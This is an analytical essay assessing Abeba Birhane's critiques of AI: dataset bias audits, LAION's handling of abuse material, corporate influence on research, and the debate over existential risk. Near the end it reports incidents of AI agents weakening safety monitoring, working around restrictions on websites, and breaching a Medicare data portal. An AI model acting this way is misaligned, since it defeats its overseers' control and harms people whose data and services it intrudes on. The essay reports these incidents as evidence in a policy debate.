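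The gaps between groups support Birhane better than that headline does. In ViT-B-32, the rate fell for everyone, but it fell much more for white men, so the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. The gap also grew in ViT-L-14, from 4 points to 16, and shrank only in ViT-B-16, from 26 points to 23. In every case, Black men received the label more often than other men.

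These results don't measure how often a real product would call someone a criminal. OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), notes that developers can define any classes they like and the model will still give some result. Here seven of the eight labels were insulting, and the models had to assign one of them. Birhane and colleagues admit that different labels or another design could easily reverse the results. They had made the same admission in 2023, when they reported only on ViT-L-14, the one design in which the problem grew. They respond that they used the standard settings and still found harm, which is a good reason to worry about these models but a weak basis for a general claim about scale.

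The face sample is small, with 197 Black and 108 Latino people, but chance can hardly explain a rise from 12% to 77%. A more serious limitation is that the study includes only one large model design. The models also almost never used the animal labels. *DataComp* (2023), which trained similar models on a different collection of web images, likewise found that the models classified at most 0.1% of faces in any group as non-human.

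Other researchers have found some support for an effect of scale. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the habit of judging people's character from their faces. They found that the size of a CLIP model's dataset predicted how closely the structure of its biases resembled the structure of human biases. They also found such biases in Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that uses CLIP to process text.

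The most thorough audit so far is by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They examined every image they could still download, about 91% of the dataset, and used software to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people. People labelled as male, Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. The researchers could also predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models from how often men and women appeared alongside particular words in the data.

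This is the best evidence that a dataset's contents shape a model's behaviour, though that last result concerns gender, not race. The racial labels are also partly a matter of opinion. Two human judges agreed with each other at 0.654 and with the software at 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement. Girrbach and colleagues also cite another 2025 study, by Al Sahili and others, that found more gender and racial skew in models trained on the larger LAION dataset. Girrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that a dataset's composition matters more than its size.

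### What LAION did

On 19 December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the 5.8-billion-pair collection that includes LAION-2B-en, because of a different discovery. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that day that the dataset contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. Two years earlier, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had warned that LAION-400M contained illegal images of sexual abuse and argued that it might be unfit for release under such a permissive licence.

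LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of Thiel's report from the press only a day before publication, which delayed its response. It then obtained digital fingerprints of known abuse images from Thiel and from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, removed 2,236 matching links, and released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. However, the limit applies only to images those organisations already knew about, since their lists could not identify unknown ones.

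LAION also concedes that current filters alone can't keep such material out. In a 404 Media article archived by the AI Incident Database, Thiel said LAION's original attempt was "not nearly enough" and was apparently made without consulting child-safety experts.

The re-release addresses only some of Birhane's complaints. Users must now state their affiliation and accept that the data may contain disturbing content, which is close to the restricted access suggested in the 2021 audit. The stricter of the two new versions leaves out about 3% of the original pairs, including most of the sexual images. But it filters mainly by a safety score for images, an approach that left most hateful captions in place in the 2023 test, so this version probably still contains many of them.

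### What the audits add to the colonization thesis

The audits support well Birhane's claim that developers treat people as raw material. Prabhu and Birhane listed six large datasets with pictures of people and counted no consensual images in any. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane argues that ImageNet and similar datasets weakened privacy and consent and helped revive physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. The audits also support her claim that people with little power suffer most, since the insults fell heavily on Black men and on Asian, Latina and Black women.

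The audits give much less support to the idea that corporations control African societies. LAION is a non-profit that gives its data away. Companies do benefit from that data, which both Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen used, and Stability AI and Hugging Face helped sponsor LAION-5B. But sponsoring a dataset is very different from controlling a country's digital infrastructure or public debate.

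None of the audits measured harm to anyone in Africa, though the 2021 search for "Nigerian" comes closest. The 2024 test used faces from an American database, and the paper interprets its results mainly through the history of slavery and prisons in the United States.

The question of who can afford to do these audits is a better link to Birhane's critique of algorithmic colonization. Her 2024 team acknowledged that their posts at Western universities made the research easier for them than for colleagues elsewhere who lack computing power. A university in Kampala would struggle to pay for a check of the data behind an imported model if the dataset were public, and could not check it at all if the dataset were secret.

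Researchers could also use the same approach on the African cases. For example, they could test Birhane's claim about Johannesburg's Vumacam cameras directly by running matched footage of Black and white people doing the same things through the cameras' software and counting the alerts for each group.

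## Is existential risk a Western priority that crowds out present harms?

In the debate about AI, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Birhane thinks talk of it is hype that serves the AI industry. Her evidence that companies set AI's priorities is fairly good, but it does not show that existential risk is one of those priorities.

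### Who sets the agenda?

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main non-technical parts of each paper line by line and noted every quality presented as desirable, which gave them 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%, while none mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Only 15% tried to justify how the work met a social need. Two papers mentioned possible harm from the work, and only one of them discussed it.

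The share of papers with an author from a Big Tech company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. Birhane's slides for a talk, *AI For Good* (2024), credit the same study but give the rise as 11% to 58%, which doesn't match the published figures. If funding counts as well as authorship, the share of papers with Big Tech ties rose from 21% to 66%.

The growth in corporate authorship is easy to check, but identifying a paper's values takes more judgement. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values appeared in a given paper (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed much more on which were most common overall. The team also argues that these values concentrate power, for example because researchers use efficient methods to build bigger models. That is plausible, but efficient methods can also help a laboratory with little money.

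The sample also ends in 2019, well before extinction became a major public topic. The papers left out nearly every possible harm, including extinction. So the study supports Birhane's view that companies have great influence over research, but it can't show that they used that influence to promote concern about existential risk.

More recently, Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]* counted 82 main-stage speakers at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. The organisers told her to change her keynote on techno-solutionism two hours before she gave it. By her account, she removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also cut a slide about Meta's use of illegally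 torrented data. The organisers also objected to a slide that said "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of companies including Microsoft and Amazon. They told her to withdraw, then relented, and she kept the slide.

Neither piece gives the organisers' side. If her account is right, they were protecting companies from criticism of what their products already do. But she describes a summit full of commercial demonstrations and robots, and mentions no speakers warning about extinction. Enthusiasm for AI, rather than fear of extinction, probably crowded out her subject in Geneva.

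### What Birhane has said herself

Birhane has said little directly about existential risk. Her March 2024 slides include the heading "Over-hyped and misleading 'concerns'", which probably refers to fear of extinction, since the talk came less than a year after prominent researchers and executives had signed open letters about it. The heading alone is not an argument, however. She does make a claim about distraction in the same slides, but it is about techno-solutionism, which she says can "distract attention and resources away from root causes" of social problems. Other critics, such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, have attacked existential-risk talk much more explicitly, and it would be a mistake to attribute their arguments to Birhane.

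Her clearest statement is *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), an article written with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They write that policymakers "should stop peddling in unscientific discourse about 'AGI' and 'superintelligence.'" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. The article supports an open letter whose signatories wanted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to retract her May 2025 statement that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026.

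This is mainly an objection to optimism about AI. Shrishak and Birhane complain that the Commission is buying AI tools and planning to triple data-centre capacity because it believes technology executives. As a direct cost, they cite the Commission's own AI system, at about €7 million over three years. They also cite the nearly €200 million the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, but those contracts cover much more than AI, and some of the spending came before the current excitement about it. The environmental impact is more substantial, since data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

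Birhane's remedy is close to what some people worried about extinction want. She told Goudarzi that "larger, bigger scale general AI has to go" and that small communities should control smaller models built for particular purposes. She also complained that a toaster must pass stricter tests than an AI system before it goes on sale. Someone who feared a rogue superintelligence could also want smaller models and stricter testing, though for quite different reasons.

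### Why did she help write the Vatican appeal?

In September 2025, Birhane joined a working group that wrote an appeal to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists 18 drafters, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists who warn about existential risk. The text, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, begins with harms that AI "is already causing", including wider inequality and the concentration of power. It then calls on governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until there is both "clear and broad public consent" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

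Birhane had probably not changed her mind, since she called talk of superintelligence unscientific only two months later. Compromise is a better explanation. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), a participant's newsletter account, describes line-by-line and sometimes heated discussions, including a debate about what "superintelligence" meant. The finished text attributes the word to "many in the AI research community", which a sceptic could accept.

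The appeal also contains a lot that Birhane had wanted for years. It opposes mass surveillance and monopoly over AI's benefits, and it asks companies to listen to data workers and communities harmed by AI. In Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), she called it "an important move". Her comment there was about big technology companies, governments, genocide and surveillance, and did not mention superintelligence.

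The superintelligence clause also fits her concern about power. Someone who expects a company to fail at building superintelligence can still want to stop it from spending vast sums on the attempt without public consent. Still, asking leaders to ban superintelligence is in some tension with telling them to stop talking about it, since legislators would have to discuss it to ban it.

### Does fear of extinction distract people?

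Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the best direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

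Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People considered these harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The title therefore slightly overstates the findings, but they are good evidence against a large effect on individual readers.

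The experiments provide much weaker evidence about governments and funders. A voter can worry about two problems at once more easily than a regulator can assign the same employee to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

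Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why concern about extinction could lead institutions to give present harms either less attention or more. If there is a fixed pool of money and attention for AI's social effects, more for extinction means less for bias. But alarm about extinction could also enlarge the pool, and some of the extra might go to present harms. Häggström, who mostly sympathises with the safety side, cites a study by Grunewald of indicators such as policy, Google searches and funding for AI ethics organisations. Grunewald found that attention to present harms mostly held steady or grew after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. But ChatGPT had made AI of every kind more newsworthy, so nobody can tell how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

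Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction claim into four supposed effects of existential-risk talk:

- more hype and investment
- technology executives dominating policy debates while arguing for self-regulation
- companies steering public discussion towards future risks
- politicians writing laws for future AI

For each one, they ask whether it is happening, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction dominated lawmakers' priorities, at least in California.

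Swoboda and colleagues' case is weaker on companies. They point out that Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable", but a public apology is little evidence of what a company tells legislators in private. One of them also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They accept that there can be some trade-offs. For instance, money spent removing bias from a dataset may do nothing to keep a future system under control.

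*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the institutional case against the companies. Kayser-Bril notes that von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but he has no direct evidence that the warning led to that push, and ordinary lobbying about costs and competitiveness could explain it just as well.

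Pratyusha Kalluri, a co-author of Birhane's own study, had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was also a major funder of work on existential risk. This is a small counterexample on funding because it shows that the same funder can support work on both present harms and existential risk, though a single fellowship is little evidence about budgets as a whole.

### Is the concern only Western?

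All the participants in the experiments were in the United States or Britain, so the results don't show how people in Nigeria or Indonesia would rank extinction against a biased loan decision.

Scepticism about advanced AI can be as Western as fear of it. According to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), the first signatories of the letter to von der Leyen came from Europe, Britain and North America. Most members of the Vatican group also worked in Europe and North America, though the group included the Nigerian digital-rights activist Nnenna Nwakanma.

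African organisations have begun to work on AI safety themselves. SPRITE+'s *When AI Fails* describes a two-day forum that AI Safety Nigeria held in Abuja in August 2026, with about 25 people attending in person and 11 more online each day. Most of the programme would have suited Birhane, with sessions on biased credit scoring, debt recovery, facial recognition and data sovereignty. But it also included a technical session on AI control, safety researchers' term for keeping AI systems in check even if they try to get around their restrictions. The participants apparently saw no need to choose between the two subjects. A critic could still see Western influence in the forum, because SPRITE+, which supported it, is a British research network.

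Other scholars with African ties share Birhane's priorities. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), Jecker, Atuire (a Ghanaian philosopher) and colleagues argue that ethicists should begin with the power of giant AI companies and work with the communities that AI already harms.

China is the clearest counterexample to the idea that only the West worries about existential risk. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay shows that the concern has reached the political establishment of the West's main rival in AI, though it doesn't show what ordinary Chinese people think. Birhane could reply that China is a technological power too, and that the countries building advanced AI are still deciding which risks matter for everyone else. That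 claim would be easier to defend, but it would be about technological powers in general rather than the West.

### Has AI outgrown her scepticism?

The phrase "mere mathematical snake oil", from Birhane's 2020 article, is now plainly wrong as a description of AI in general. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with Claude, his company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI agents also often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

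Von der Leyen's forecast looks much better as a result. She expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and in mathematics it did at least that. The signatories' complaint about her evidence was still reasonable, because a sales pitch can be a poor basis for policy even if it turns out to be true. But Shrishak and Birhane went further and called the whole discussion of AGI and superintelligence unscientific, a claim that looks much weaker now.

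Some of her narrower claims have held up better. In her 2024 slides, she says that the more socially complex a problem is, the less able machine learning is to capture it. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, but there is no comparable check on whether a stranger's face looks "suspicious" because, as she argued in 2020, faces do not show such traits. Software sold to detect them still won't work, however good AI becomes at mathematics.

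Loss of control has also become less speculative. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. These incidents were very far from extinction, and Anthropic called the impact of those involving Claude minimal. But people worried about existential risk had predicted this kind of behaviour, and the incidents make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as hype.

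In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The breach blurs the line between present and future harms, because it was a privacy problem and also a warning about how hard AI may be to control. It is also an example of what worries Birhane most, since a foreign company's system intruded on a public service and the government didn't know for months.

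Her argument about power could therefore hold despite her mistake about capability. She argues that a few companies decide what to build, while other people suffer many of the harms and have little say. This argument doesn't depend on AI being useless. If anything, more capable AI strengthens it, because a country that relies on foreign suppliers has more to lose when the product matters more. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes the related point that a "rogue human" with AI is likely to become dangerous well before a rogue AI does.

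The mistake matters more for her advice. Governments could safely ignore superintelligence if it were only a marketing slogan, but if companies have a real chance of building it, ignoring it leaves the decision to them. Choosing small models under community control also means giving up more as large ones improve. A clinic in Malawi might accept a slightly worse local system to stay independent, but asking its patients to accept that system would be much harder if the foreign one were far better at diagnosing them.
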